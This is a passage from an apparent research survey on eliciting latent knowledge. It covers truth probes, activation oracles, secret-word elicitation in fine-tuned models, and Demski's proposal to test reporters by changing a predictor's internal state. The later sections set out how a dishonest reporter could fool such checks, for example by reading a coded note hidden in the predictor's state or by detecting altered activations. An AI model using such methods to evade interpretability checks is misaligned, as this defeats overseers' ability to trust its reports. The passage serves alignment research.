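Here w is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, and μ is the average activation. The reflection moves an activation on the "true" side of the average to its mirror image on the "false" side. Reflecting along the difference-in-means direction affected the models' answers far more than reflecting along the logistic regression direction. Two probes can therefore be about equally good at reading the truth even though their directions affect the models' answers by very different amounts. In the middle layers, where the difference-in-means probes generalised best, reflecting along even their direction had a fairly small effect.

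Mallen and colleagues had correct labels for all their questions, and their fine-tuning rewarded the models for giving correct answers when the prompt named Alice. They point out that a different kind of model might always rely on a mechanism that does not track the truth, and go wrong only on questions people cannot check. A probe trained on the questions people can check might then detect that mechanism instead of the truth.

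A probe can go wrong even on simple facts. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) trained probes on statements such as "The city of Bokaro is in India" and tested them on negated ones such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China". He measured performance by d′, which is 0 at chance, increases as the probe better separates true statements from false ones, and is negative if the probe tends to rank false statements above true ones. In the base versions of two models, OLMo 2 and Apertus 1.5, the probes scored −1.28 and −1.43 on the negated statements. They had apparently learned to detect whether a city and a country belong together, regardless of the word "not".

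Probes trained on labelled examples of the negated statements separated true from false perfectly, so the models did represent the truth of those statements in some form. But the designers of a reporter have no such labels for facts they cannot check. They have to train the probe on the equivalent of the simple statements and hope it has learned to detect truth rather than something else.

### Reading a secret word

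Training a probe requires labelled examples, but some other methods of looking for a fact do not. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) tested two such methods on 20 copies of Google's Gemma 2 9B, each fine-tuned to play a version of the game Taboo in which it gives hints about its own secret word but never says it. The researchers knew each word, but it did not appear in the prompt or the training data, so the model had to infer it from the hints in its training examples.

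One method, the logit lens, takes activations from an intermediate layer and applies the network's last step to them, the one that turns activations into probabilities for the next word. The other uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Cywiński and colleagues looked for the words or features that were most active on average while the model gave its response. They compared these methods with several that use only the model's text:

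| Method | Models whose word it found in at least one of 10 attempts |
|---|---|
| Asking for the word | 0% |
| Prompts designed to trick the model | 17.5% |
| Logit lens, best guess | 35% |
| Sparse autoencoder, best guess | 35% |
| Sparse autoencoder, five best guesses | 55% |
| Making the model continue "My secret word is", after some play | 70% |
| Logit lens, five best guesses | 75% |
| Another model guessing from the hints | 95% |

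Reading the activations revealed words that the models would not give when asked. But the most successful method had another language model guess the word from the hints, without using the activations. Cywiński and colleagues doubt that this would work on a model that was actively concealing a goal. The method depends on the useful hints that a Taboo model has to give, and a thief's screen is meant to remove such hints.

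The models probably use their representation of the word to produce hints, since they need the word to play the game. But finding the word in an intermediate layer does not by itself show that they use that representation.

### Training one model to read another

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations in ordinary language. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, start with a copy of the model they want to study, the target. They record activations v from the target and add them to the oracle's own activations h at a few placeholder words in its prompt:

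h ← h + ‖h‖ v/‖v‖

The scaling gives the added vector the same length as the one already there. The prompt then contains a question, such as whether the text is positive, and training rewards the oracle for answering correctly.

This procedure changes only the oracle's activations. It never reruns the target with an altered state, so the training signal contains no information about what the target does with the state that the oracle reads.

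The oracles learn from about a million examples of three kinds. In some, the target has read instructions to behave in a certain way, such as talking like a pirate, and the oracle answers questions about that behaviour. As Anthropic explains, a model that can see the instructions writes the correct answers. Other examples come from seven existing datasets with yes-or-no labels, such as whether a statement is true. In the rest, the oracle predicts the words before or after the point the activations came from, and the text itself provides the answer.

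All these labels depend only on the text, not on what the target represents. Suppose two targets process the same film review, and only one represents it as sarcastic. Both get the same label. An oracle that reconstructs the text from the activations and then answers as a good reader would can do very well in training without reporting anything the target inferred from the text.

Even so, the oracles generalised far beyond their training. Karvonen and colleagues tested them on models fine-tuned to have a secret or a bad habit, although the oracles had been trained only on activations from the original models. On three of four such auditing tasks, the best oracle matched or beat the best earlier method. In the Taboo game, it found the secret word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier interpretability method in that comparison. In the fourth task, the target follows hidden instructions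 that arrive in encoded form. The oracle was right 59% of the time, against 52% for the earlier interpretability methods, but prompting the target worked better still.

Another test makes it hard to attribute the oracles' results to reconstructing the text alone. Karvonen and colleagues taught models facts about 100 invented people, such as Maria Silva's favourite food, and then gave them only a prompt such as "My name is Maria Silva", which contains none of those facts. With the full training data, oracles for the three open models answered questions about the facts correctly about 14% of the time, compared with 5% without oracle training. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. These scores are low, but they suggest that the oracles can read information that the target model learned and that is not in the prompt.

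On less favourable tasks, reconstruction explains more of the oracles' apparent success. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that many apparent successes of oracles for Alibaba's Qwen3 came from paraphrasing text near the activation. The oracles also often gave answers too vague to be wrong, and made up details when pushed to be specific. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) think the poor results are partly due to how the answers were scored. On a test for sycophancy, the original oracle answered "no" so often that its accuracy was 50%, but the relative probabilities of "yes" and "no" still separated the cases well, with an AUROC of 0.83.

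Bauer and colleagues also changed the training questions. They had a language model split the target's written reasoning in two and generate questions about the later part that would be hard to answer from the earlier text but that the activations might help with. This ties the labels more closely to the target, because they depend on what the target wrote later. Together with other changes, the new questions raised the oracles' score on a new set of tests from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance. The oracles still often made up details. An oracle's state might also correlate with the target's later words for the wrong reason, as h₂ does with y in the two-unit network.

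A more powerful reader can draw conclusions that the target model has not drawn, a problem that a simple probe largely avoids. Anthropic gives the example of a model that represents several clues about a user but has not put them together. An oracle trained to guess where users come from might infer from these clues that the user is Irish, and report this as if the model believed it. The report could be true and useful, but it would not be an honest report of the model's belief, because the model had not formed one about where the user came from.

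An oracle's stated confidence is a poor guide to which of its answers to trust. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) compares five ways to measure confidence on four oracles, and asking the oracle how sure it is did worst on all four. Asking the same question several times and checking whether the answers agree works better. On the Taboo game, Bauer and colleagues' oracle was right 46.6% of the time overall, but 94.3% of the time in the 19.4% of cases where at least eight of ten answers agreed. Agreement shows that an answer is stable, but an oracle that always makes the same inference on the target's behalf would also give stable answers.

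A missing answer is also hard to interpret because an oracle may fail to mention a concept that is present in the target. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026), which examines oracles with blind spots for particular concepts, distinguishes between concepts that one can decode from the activations and concepts that the oracle names.

Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their method gives up the ability to test a hypothesis with a targeted intervention. If an oracle reports that a target plans to mention a diamond, one could remove the diamond from the target's state and see whether the plan changes. Other researchers take their training labels from such patching experiments, so the training signal depends on what the target does.

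### When the answer does not follow the representation

Laubrock's study used both probes and patching, and shows what patching adds. He compared six open base models with versions that had gone through post-training, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant. Using probes, he found that the truth of the negated statements was available in every base model, but several models' answers did not reflect it. Apertus ranked the statements the wrong way round, with a d′ of −0.88, although a probe on its activations scored the maximum, 4.54. After the first stage of post-training, its answers also scored 4.54. The probe's score was the same before and after, so it did not show what had changed.

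Laubrock copied activations from the post-trained model into the base model as it processed the same prompt. He did this separately for the words of the statement and for the instruction after it to answer "True" or "False". Patching the activations for the instruction halfway through the network was enough to repair the answers. On the statements used for this test, it raised d′ from −0.87 to 4.15 in Apertus and from 0.63 to 3.26 in OLMo 2.

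This suggests that post-training mainly changed how the models read out what they already represented, but the two models differed in earlier layers. In OLMo 2, patching only the words of the statement at layer 12 transferred 82% of the improvement, while in Apertus it never transferred more than 23%. So post-training had also changed how OLMo 2 represented a negated statement. Probes trained on the negated statements scored perfectly throughout, so they could not show this difference. Laubrock therefore bases his claim about readout on the patching experiments, but he cautions that they show where the difference is at a given layer, not which computation produced it.

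Post-training can also make answers worse. Laubrock asked the same models whether German texts were written by a person or an AI system. Probes separated the two kinds of text well, with a median d′ of 1.35 for short chat messages and 3.70 for textbook summaries, but the models' answers were often near or below chance. Across the six model families, post-training lowered the answers' d′ by 0.34 on average. The probes may have detected ordinary features of style that the network had never connected with authorship. A simple classifier that used only word frequencies scored 1.73 on the chat messages, better than the typical probe, so the results don't show that the models knew who wrote the texts and failed to say so.

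In the last experiment, Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations and about 2,000 correctly labelled news texts by people and AI systems. Its answers about other news texts became almost perfect. On chat messages, its d′ was −0.58, compared with 0.04 without the news examples. A probe could still read authorship from its activations about as well as before.

The features that mark AI-written news indicate human writing in chat messages. To check whether the fine-tuned model was following these features, Laubrock trained a probe on news texts in the original base model and applied it to the chats. The fine-tuned model's answers correlated strongly with the probe's scores (0.68), while those of a model trained on random labels did not (0.04). Training on correct answers had thus produced a reporter of a variable that the network did represent, but which was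 different from the one in the question, so the reporter was neither a direct translator nor a human simulator. The two variables had agreed on every type of text in the labelled examples.

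## The proposal to test a reporter by changing the predictor's state

An experimenter who can change the predictor's internal state can change one variable and leave another alone, instead of waiting for an example on which the two differ. Abram Demski's *ELK Thought Dump* (2022) proposed a way to train reporters on such changes, and the Alignment Research Center (ARC) gave the proposal one of the 32 prizes in its contest.

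ARC presents the proposal as a new use for the intuition behind penalising reporters that rely on late stages of the predictor's computation. Christiano and colleagues had found a case in which that penalty favours the wrong reporter. A skilled robber first tampers with the camera, and will take the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the predictor has computed the tampering, the computation so far determines that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not whether the robber will take it. A reporter that stops there and answers "safe" relies on less of the computation than an honest one.

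Demski's test checks whether the reporter's answers change in the right way when the predictor's state changes. It does not limit what the reporter reads.

### When a translation is right

Demski treats the problem as one of meaning. Suppose Alice wants to judge whether Bob's beliefs are true. She can compare them only with her own beliefs, not directly with reality, and she needs a shared language to do so. If Bob is facing another way, his "left" differs from hers, but both can use "west". A predictor's state is like a private language suited to forecasting what its camera will show, and the reporter has to translate it into terms that people share. Since many translations are possible, Demski needs a standard for choosing between them.

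His standard is counterfactual correspondence: a translation is right if changes made on one side have matching consequences on the other. Suppose a translation pairs one number in the predictor's state with the temperature of the vault and another with the reading on its thermometer. Raising the first number should then raise the second. Raising the second should leave the first alone, because holding a thermometer in your hand doesn't heat the room. If τ is the translation and h the predictor's state, the requirement is

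τ(run(change(h))) = run′(change′(τ(h)))

On the left, the experimenter changes the predictor's state, lets the predictor compute the consequences, and translates the result. On the right, the experimenter translates the original state first, makes the corresponding change in a person's causal model of the vault, and works out the consequences in that model. The simplest way to train a reporter with this test is to penalise it whenever someone finds a change for which the two sides differ.

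Demski takes the idea from a debate about what it means for a physical object to carry out a computation. Some philosophers argue that any sufficiently complex object carries out every computation, which would make the notion trivial. One could, after the fact, pair the successive states of a wall clock with the steps of any program. But we couldn't use this pairing to work out what would have happened if one of the steps had been different. Demski thinks a careful definition of computation avoids this problem, and his requires the pairing to still hold when the states are changed. A reporter that has only matched people's labels on ordinary scenes has a similar problem, because nobody has checked its translation on states other than those that occurred.

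### Predictors that reason backwards

The most direct way to apply the standard is to compare the predictor's computation with the world. Some models reproduce the causes and effects of the thing they model. In a computer simulation of a hurricane, for example, changing the air pressure in one place has effects that spread much as they would in the storm. If all predictors worked like this, people could find the part that represents a hurricane by looking for computations with the same pattern of causes and effects.

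Demski points out that many do not. Suppose a thief comes to the vault on 10% of nights. The diamond is missing on 90% of those nights and on 1% of the others, when the owner has lent it out. A predictor could use forward sampling, which draws each event after its causes. It first draws whether a thief comes, then whether the diamond is missing. If an experimenter overwrites the diamond's value with "missing", the draw for the thief stays the same. This matches the world, where removing the diamond by hand doesn't make it more likely that a thief has come.

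The predictor could use the same model with Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a method for inferring what probably happened from evidence. One common form starts by guessing a value for every unobserved variable. It then goes through these variables one at a time, drawing a new value for each that fits the current values of all the other variables. Over many rounds, the frequency of each value approaches its probability given the evidence.

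If the experimenter sets the diamond variable to "missing" and holds it there, the predictor's next draw for the thief depends on that value. Out of 1,000 nights, the diamond is missing on 90 of the 100 nights with a thief and on 9 of the other 900. The predictor therefore draws "thief" with a probability of 90/99, or 91%. Information has passed from the effect, the missing diamond, to its cause, the thief. The variable does represent the diamond, but its physical causes and effects would suggest that it doesn't.

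This difficulty arises in Christiano and colleagues' main test case, where the predictor also works by inference. It takes the first part of the video and the planned actions as given and computes the probabilities of everything else, so a frame in which the pedestal is already empty would affect what it infers about the hours before.

Demski concludes that what matters is the predictor's own view of a change's consequences, and that overwriting part of its implementation may not reveal this view. In the MCMC example, the right change also stops the predictor from using the diamond's value when it draws the thief, which brings the probability back to 10%. But making this change requires knowing how the predictor reasons, and finding that out is the problem the reporter was supposed to solve.

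### The procedure

Demski's response is to use the reporter for both jobs. It should be able to answer questions from the predictor's state, and also to modify the predictor so that it reasons as if a given answer were different. People then compare the reporter's answers before and after the change with what their own model of the world would lead them to expect. ARC's version replaces the second ability with a search that uses the reporter's answers as its guide:

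1. Take a case from the training data, with the predictor's state h, and let a person question the reporter about it.
2. Choose a question Q and a new answer A, either at random or at the person's suggestion.
3. Find the smallest change δ to the state that makes the reporter R give that answer:

   minimise size(δ) subject to R(h + δ, Q) = A

4. Recompute everything in the predictor that comes after the changed part.
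5. Run the reporter afresh on the new state, with no record of Q, A or the change, and ask it further questions.
6. Have the person judge whether the answers are plausible, and use this judgement to train the reporter.

The change that the search finds depends on the reporter, because the search stops when the reporter gives the requested answer. Two reporters that answered identically on every case in step 1 may therefore lead to different changes in step 3.

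Running the reporter afresh is meant to keep it from having access to the answer someone asked for. With that access, it could make its other answers fit the requested one without using information from the predictor.

### A small vault

The procedure is easiest to follow on a model with four variables. A thief comes or doesn't, a screen is in front of the camera or isn't, the diamond is present or missing, and the video shows the diamond or an empty pedestal. The predictor computes whether the diamond is present from whether a thief comes, then computes the video from the diamond and the screen. The video shows the diamond if it is present or the screen is up. The direct translator answers questions about the diamond from the diamond variable, and the human simulator answers them from the video.

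In the original scene, the diamond is present and there is no thief or screen. The person asks for a change to the predictor's state that makes the reporter answer "no" to "Is the diamond on the pedestal?" If the reporter is the direct translator, setting the diamond to "missing" is enough. When the predictor recomputes the video, it shows an empty pedestal. The reporter then answers that the diamond is gone and that the video shows an empty pedestal, which is consistent.

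The human simulator passes as well. It answers "no" only if the video is empty, and setting the diamond to "missing" is one way to empty it. Asked about the diamond and the footage, it gives the same answers as the direct translator. For the reporters to differ, the change has to leave the video as it was:

| Change to the original scene | Video after recomputing | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? | Answer the judge expects |
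|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Diamond set to missing | Empty pedestal | No | No | No |
| Diamond set to missing, screen set to up | Diamond | No | Yes | No |

To get the last of these changes, the person can ask for a scene in which the diamond is gone but the footage still shows it. This change alters two variables, so a search for the smallest change would not choose it if the person asked only for the diamond to be gone. Questions chosen at random would also seldom call for it, so the designers have to ask for misleading footage on purpose.

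The outcome for the human simulator depends on who makes the change. In ARC's version, the search fails because the simulator reports that the diamond is there whenever the video shows it, so no state satisfies the request. In Demski's version, a simulator with a good understanding of the predictor could make the change correctly. But when it runs afresh on the new state, it answers "yes" based on the video, and the judge marks this as wrong.

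A question about the thief might separate the reporters even when the video is empty. The direct translator answers that no thief came, since nobody changed that variable. The human simulator answers that one probably did, because a person would conclude this from an empty pedestal. A judge who treats the change as an intervention expects earlier events to stay the same, and so prefers the direct translator's answer. But a judge who considers only whether the story is plausible may prefer the simulator's, since it is stranger for a diamond to disappear without a thief. ARC's wording leaves room for this mistake because the person judges whether the answers are plausible. Demski's wording avoids it by comparing the answers with a human model under the same intervention.

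### What the judge knows

Christiano and colleagues had tried to give the judge an advantage over the reporter by staging real events. In their scheme, a person operates the vault, tries to fool observers, and then labels the scene using their own knowledge of the plan. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42, and exploits number 9. An observer checks numbers 12, 17 and 90 and concludes that nobody has tampered with the camera. Training then penalizes a reporter that says what this observer would believe.

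The scheme fails because a reporter could score perfectly in training by checking all 100 weaknesses and would still miss an attack based on some fact about transistors that no person knows.

Demski's test doesn't require anyone to be able to carry out the theft, because the judge can stipulate that the diamond is gone and the footage doesn't show it. In Friedl and colleagues' terms, the diamond's position becomes observable for the judge but remains latent for anyone who has only the footage. Their impossibility theorem doesn't directly apply, since it covers training that depends only on behaviour, and the grades in Demski's test depend on altered internal states. But the difficulty they describe would return if a dishonest reporter could also pass this test.

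The judge knows which change they asked for, but not whether the altered state represents a missing diamond, because the search stopped based on the reporter's answer. Suppose a reporter answers questions about the diamond from a variable that represents the lighting. The search will then turn off the lights, and the reporter will say that the diamond is gone. Further questions are meant to expose this error, since turning off the lights has different consequences from removing a diamond. They can do so only if someone asks about those consequences and knows what they should be.

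The advantage also depends on not telling the reporter about the change. Under Demski's rule, the reporter answers each question by examining the predictor, without being told what was altered or what the other answers were. With that information, a human simulator could pass the test by predicting what a person who knew the diamond was gone would say. Demski recognized that the reporter might still get this information, for example from a note left in the predictor's state.

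### Whether the smallest change is the right one

The predictor recomputes an event's consequences when it reruns its computation, so in principle only the event needs to change. Faking the consequences one by one would take many more changes. This is why the proposal chooses the smallest change, which should be the one that alters only the event.

The argument assumes that the predictor stores the event compactly. In a predictor that records what is at each position in space, removing the diamond might require changing thousands of entries, while making a thief come might require changing only a few. If the search checks the reporter's answer after recomputing the rest of the state, it will find the change that brings the thief before the one that only removes the diamond. The judge then gets a consistent account of a burglary, although they asked only about the diamond. Which change is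 smallest also depends on whether size means the number of activations changed or the total amount they change.

ARC expects the proposal to work best when the predictor literally performs inference in a Bayes net, a network of variables linked by probabilities. The proposal would work better still if each of the reporter's answers depended on a fixed set of those variables, but ARC does not think this is possible in general.

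*Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (Liu and Chen, 2026) tested the middle of the procedure, in which someone changes a predictor's state once and lets the predictor compute what follows. The predictor was a recurrent network that carried a state of 192 numbers from one moment to the next and forecast the motion of two colliding discs in a closed arena. Its training data included ordinary runs and copies of them in which one disc's speed in one direction suddenly changed.

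Liu and Chen compared the network's states in pairs of training runs with and without such a change, and extracted the main directions in which the states differed. They then fitted a simple formula for how far to move the state along each direction to get a requested change in speed. Four was the smallest number of directions they tested that met their criteria. After a single change to its state, the network ran for 12 steps without further observations, and its forecast followed the course the discs would have taken with the new speed. The result met their replication rule, set in advance, of success in at least two of three newly trained networks. The method also worked when they changed one disc's speed in both directions at once, although they had fitted the formula only to single changes.

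Changing a disc's position worked less well, and the changes failed the controls that checked whether the effect was specific to what the researchers had requested. This is discouraging for the vault example, since moving the diamond also means changing an object's position. But a diamond on a pedestal may be easier to represent than a moving disc.

Liu and Chen also had a simulator, which they could use to work out exactly what should follow from each change, and they found the right directions by running the network on observations in which the change had already happened. The vault's designers have no such simulator. For a theft that nobody can detect, they also have no labelled examples from which to learn the directions, so the reporter has to supply the change instead.

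### When the judge has the wrong causal model

The procedure needs a person who knows what should follow from a change. Demski says plainly that it won't work if people and the predictor disagree about what causes what, as they will if the predictor understands the world better. He suggests representing people's uncertainty by several causal models m, each with a probability, and averaging the penalty over them:

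penalty(R) = Σ P(m) × mismatch(R, m)

A reporter whose story fits only improbable models is then likely to be a bad one. Suppose people think there is a 70% chance that the vault's camera runs on mains power and a 30% chance that it has a battery. They ask what would happen if the power failed, and score a mismatch as 1:

| The reporter's answer | Mismatch if mains (70%) | Mismatch if battery (30%) | Average penalty |
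|---|---|---|---|
| The footage stops | 0 | 1 | 0.3 |
| The footage continues | 1 | 0 | 0.7 |
| The diamond vanishes | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |

The absurd answer gets the highest penalty. But if the predictor has correctly inferred that the camera has a battery, the direct translator gives the answer that the footage continues, and its penalty is more than twice that of a reporter that gives the answer people find most likely. Predictable mistakes in labels favour the wrong reporter in the same way.

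Designers could limit the damage by testing only changes whose consequences people are sure of. People may not know how a theft happened, but they know that a stolen diamond is no longer on its pedestal and that a screen can hide this from a camera. These tests are enough to distinguish the two reporters in the small vault, but they leave out much of what the predictor knows and people do not. Demski argues that, without access to the truth, the prior plausibility of a reporter's story is in some sense the best evidence available, though he does not regard the human model as a gold standard.

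### Dominoes and the meaning of "know"

The same essay contains an objection to using counterfactuals to decide what a predictor knows. The philosopher Robert Nozick proposed that someone knows a statement if it is true, they believe it, they would not believe it if it were false, and they would believe it if it were true. Demski considers a predictor that has seen someone push the first domino in a long row and knows that nothing will interfere, so it knows that the last domino will fall. If somebody held the last domino up, the predictor would still expect it to fall, because it has seen only the push. If "would" refers to interventions, the predictor therefore fails Nozick's third condition and does not count as knowing that the last domino will fall, although it plainly does know this.

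Demski therefore prefers to read "would" in terms of conditional probability. Across all the cases the predictor might face, its expectation that the last domino will fall is correlated with the domino actually falling. For a reporter, this means that X being true should be highly correlated with the reporter saying X. Demski considers a high correlation both necessary and sufficient for trusting the reporter, but he adds that a correlation in training may not hold once the system is in use. The correlations that designers can measure also don't distinguish a human simulator from a direct translator.

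Christiano and colleagues use a counterfactual test that the predictor in the domino example would pass. They treat it as one sign of knowledge if the predictor's output gets a much lower loss in the real world than it would in a world where a different answer was correct. The forecast that the last domino will fall gets a low loss in reality, and would get a high loss if somebody held the domino up. This test keeps the prediction fixed and changes the world, so it doesn't matter that the predictor would have failed to detect the hand holding the domino.

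The domino objection is also weaker against the training procedure than against the definition of knowledge. Holding up a real domino doesn't change the predictor's state, so an honest reporter should still say that the domino will fall. If Demski's procedure changes that state so that the predictor expects the last domino to stand, an honest reporter should say that it will stand, whatever happens to the real one. The procedure therefore tests whether the reporter follows the predictor, and people need other evidence that the predictor is right.

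Demski also describes what an ideal reporter would do if correlation were the standard. To answer a question about X, it would compute

P_H(X | t)

where t is the complete record of the predictor's computation and P_H is the probability that a person would assign after thinking about that record for as long as necessary. If some other reporter were better and people could come to understand why, their reasoning would already include its advice. Demski admits that the proposal is slightly absurd, since it amounts to asking people to study the predictor and see what they can find out. Its value is as a target for practical methods to approximate.

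### Changing the input instead

Changing the predictor's input would avoid some of these difficulties, but changing its state can test everything that changing the input can, and more. Every change to the input acts through the state, so an experimenter who alters the activations can produce any state that altering the footage or the planned actions would produce, as well as states that correspond to no input.

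Only a change to the state could distinguish the two-unit network of the previous section from its twin. This distinction has no practical importance if no input will ever make the units differ. It matters if the designers cannot produce an input that makes them differ but the system may meet one later, such as a theft too sophisticated for anyone to plan. By changing the state, the designers may be able to test the reporter on such a theft without knowing how a thief would do it.

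A drawback of changing the predictor's state is that it may also test the reporter on states that will never occur. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) calls an altered activation divergent if it lies outside the range that inputs of the intended kind produce. Such an activation can switch on a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive in ordinary use but affects behaviour after the intervention.

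Suppose the predictor stores the diamond's position in two places and the search changes only one of them, creating a disagreement that no real scene would produce. A direct translator that is honest in every real state might answer wrongly in this one, and training would penalise it. A human simulator might learn to treat the disagreement as a sign that it was being tested. The designers could check whether the altered state diverges from real ones by comparing it with states from real scenes of the same kind, but they have no labelled scenes of undetectable theft to use.

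Changes to the input don't create such states, and they can also be written in a form that people can read. *Auditing LMs with counterfactual search*, which cites Demski's counterfactuals, proposes searching for alternative inputs to a language model that are close to the original. It measures the distance between an input x and an alternative x′ by negative pointwise mutual information, which can be written

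d(x, x′) = −log [P(x′ | x) / P(x′)]

where P is the probability that the language model gives to a text. An alternative is close if reading x makes it much more likely than it would otherwise be. This makes "small" mean that the model sees a connection between the two texts, even if they differ in many words. It also makes the measure depend on the model under examination.

Other researchers have asked language models to make the smallest change themselves, by editing a text just enough to change their own answer to it. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) found that these edits are unreliable as explanations. It is also hard to tell how far an edit is from the smallest possible one, because there are infinitely many possible texts. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models are consistently better at changing their own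 answers, with a correlation of 0.87 between model size and success rate. The edits stayed close in meaning to the original text at every model size.

These results suggest that a capable reporter might learn to propose changes that alter its own answers, one of the abilities Demski's version requires. In these studies, however, an edit counts as successful if it changes the model's prediction, so a human simulator could succeed by editing the scene until a person watching the video would change their mind.

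Restricting the test to inputs does not remove the need for misleading footage either. The designers would have to find footage and actions that lead the predictor to expect both a theft and a camera that goes on showing the diamond. If they use a human simulator to guide the search, they will reject every such input, because the simulator outputs that the diamond is safe whenever the video shows it. If they write the inputs themselves, they are limited to thefts they can think of, as the operator was with the camera's 100 weaknesses.

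## How a dishonest reporter could pass the test, and attempted repairs

Demski's test works only if someone can change the predictor's state to represent the requested event and if the reporter cannot find out which event they requested. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) gives a counterexample to each condition.

### No small change to make

One counterexample is a non-local reporter, whose answers draw on many scattered activations instead of a fixed set. An honest reporter may also have to do this, because the predictor may not store a given fact in a fixed place.

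Suppose a predictor represents the diamond with 1,000 activations that each carry weak evidence about it, rather than with a single variable, and the direct translator goes with the majority. In one scene, 700 activations indicate that the diamond is there and 300 that it is gone. The smallest change that makes the translator answer "gone" flips 201 of the 700, which gives a majority of 501 to 499. Any 201 would do, and the new state represents almost complete uncertainty rather than a theft. Later parts of the predictor may combine the same activations in other ways, so that some still compute as if the diamond were there. If the translator reports this confused state accurately, the judge will mark it down.

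The direct translator therefore fails the test in this case, even though it answers honestly. ARC concludes that the proposal is much less sound if the reporter is non-local, and knows of no way to define the intervention that avoids the problem.

Changing part of a state also tends to produce combinations that no input would produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* proves this for a simple case in which a network's ordinary states fill a disc of radius r. Combining the horizontal coordinate of the disc's rightmost state with the vertical coordinate of its topmost state gives a point about 1.41r from the centre, outside the disc. A more general proof covers almost every shape except a box whose sides line up with the axes. In experiments, three common intervention methods all moved networks' states away from their ordinary range. A reporter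 might detect such a shift, which would reveal that someone had altered the state.

### The fake intervention

ARC's other counterexample is a dishonest reporter that uses this knowledge. It treats a fixed part of the predictor's computation as a signal. If the signal looks normal, the reporter simulates a person watching the footage. If someone has altered the signal, the reporter decodes the requested event from the alteration and simulates a person watching the same footage but answering questions about that event.

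Suppose the judge asks for a scene in which the diamond is gone but the footage still shows it:

| | Direct translator | Human simulator | Reporter with a signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change that produces the requested answer | Diamond set to missing, screen set to up | None | A coded note in the signal |
| Is the diamond there, in the altered state? | No | Yes | No |
| Is the diamond there, after a real concealed theft? | No | Yes | Yes |

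The reporter with a signal passes the test but then gives the wrong answer about a real theft, because a real thief leaves no note. It also passes when the judge asks further questions, because it predicts what a person would expect to follow from the requested event. It may outscore the direct translator where people have the wrong causal model, as with the camera's power supply, because it gives the answer they expect.

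The rule of choosing the smallest change that produces the requested answer makes this worse, because a note can be very small. Twenty on-or-off activations can encode 2²⁰ messages, enough to distinguish about a million requests, while removing the diamond itself might take thousands of changes. If the reporter reads the note, the search will therefore write the note and leave the diamond in place. The rule was meant to favour changing an event over faking each of its consequences, but writing down the name of the event takes a smaller change than either. If the designers also prefer reporters whose answers they can alter with small changes, they will prefer this reporter to the direct translator.

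The note has to remain when the predictor recomputes everything after the change, and it should not alter the predicted footage. An activation that the predictor never uses, like the second unit in the two-unit network, would work.

Demski describes a similar counterexample in *ELK Thought Dump*. There the reporter modifies the predictor itself, so it can deliberately set aside one section of the predictor for notes about the changes people have asked for. Running the reporter afresh erases its memory but leaves the notes in the predictor's state. In ARC's version, the search arrives at such a note because of how the reporter reads the signal, without anyone writing it on purpose.

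Demski points out that the test still rules out simple human imitation. To pass, a dishonest reporter needs a code, a way to read it, and the ability to simulate people's reasoning about imaginary events. Whether this is harder to learn than direct translation depends on the predictor.

### Changes that people can see

A human simulator can also pass some tests without a note, by changing more than the judge asked for. Suppose a screen stands in front of the camera in the original scene, and the diamond is safe behind it. The judge, who doesn't know about the screen, asks for a scene in which the diamond is gone. The direct translator needs only one change, setting the diamond to "missing". After that change alone, the video would still show a diamond, and the human simulator would still say the diamond is there. But if the simulator chooses the change, it can remove both the diamond and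 the screen. The video then shows an empty pedestal, and the simulator says the diamond is gone. When asked about a screen, it says there is none, as it did before, so the judge has no reason to object.

The designers could penalise large changes, which would favour the direct translator in this example. But the penalty is only one term in the loss. The simulator may still have a lower total loss, if agreeing with people's expectations reduces the other terms by more than its larger changes add to the penalty.

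Asking for scenes in which the footage stays the same helps more, because the judge can check that it does without relying on the reporter. The human simulator can't answer this request, but a reporter that uses notes can still pass.

### Attempts to get rid of the note

Demski suggests one way to catch a reporter that uses notes. Such a reporter looks in the same place for every question to find what people have requested, whereas a direct translator should look in different places for different facts. Designers could penalise a reporter for always looking in the same place.

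This assumes the note is always in the same place. A reporter could choose the note's location based on the first frame of the footage, or spread the note across the whole state. The penalty could also penalize honest reporters. If the predictor keeps its facts in a long indexed list, a direct translator has to consult the index for every question.

Another repair is to add a little random noise to the altered predictor, in the hope of destroying the note without changing the prediction. The designers would do this many times, for both real and altered scenes, and penalise a reporter whose answers change much more often in the altered ones.

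The repair assumes that a note is more fragile than the predictor's knowledge. But the reporter can repeat the note and use the majority value of each symbol. If noise corrupts each copy of a symbol 10% of the time, a majority of 11 copies is wrong only about 3 times in 10,000. Noise may hurt the direct translator more than the dishonest reporter, because the direct translator's answers change whenever the noise changes what the predictor represents. The dishonest reporter can keep its answers steady by including a description of the original scene in the note.

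Repetition takes up space, so the designers might add noise and also penalise the number of activations changed. Suppose a note takes 20 activations, and 220 if repeated 11 times. The outcome then depends on how many activations it takes to change the diamond itself:

| How the predictor stores the diamond | Changing the diamond | Short note | Note that survives noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| In one place | 100 | 20 | 220 |
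| Scattered across the state | 3,000 | 20 | 220 |

The combination works if the predictor stores the diamond in one place. Noise then makes changing the diamond a smaller change than repeating the note, whereas without noise the short note would be the smallest change. But if the information about the diamond is scattered, even the repeated note is far smaller than changing the diamond. The repair works only for predictors that represent facts compactly, so the difficulty with non-local reporters returns.

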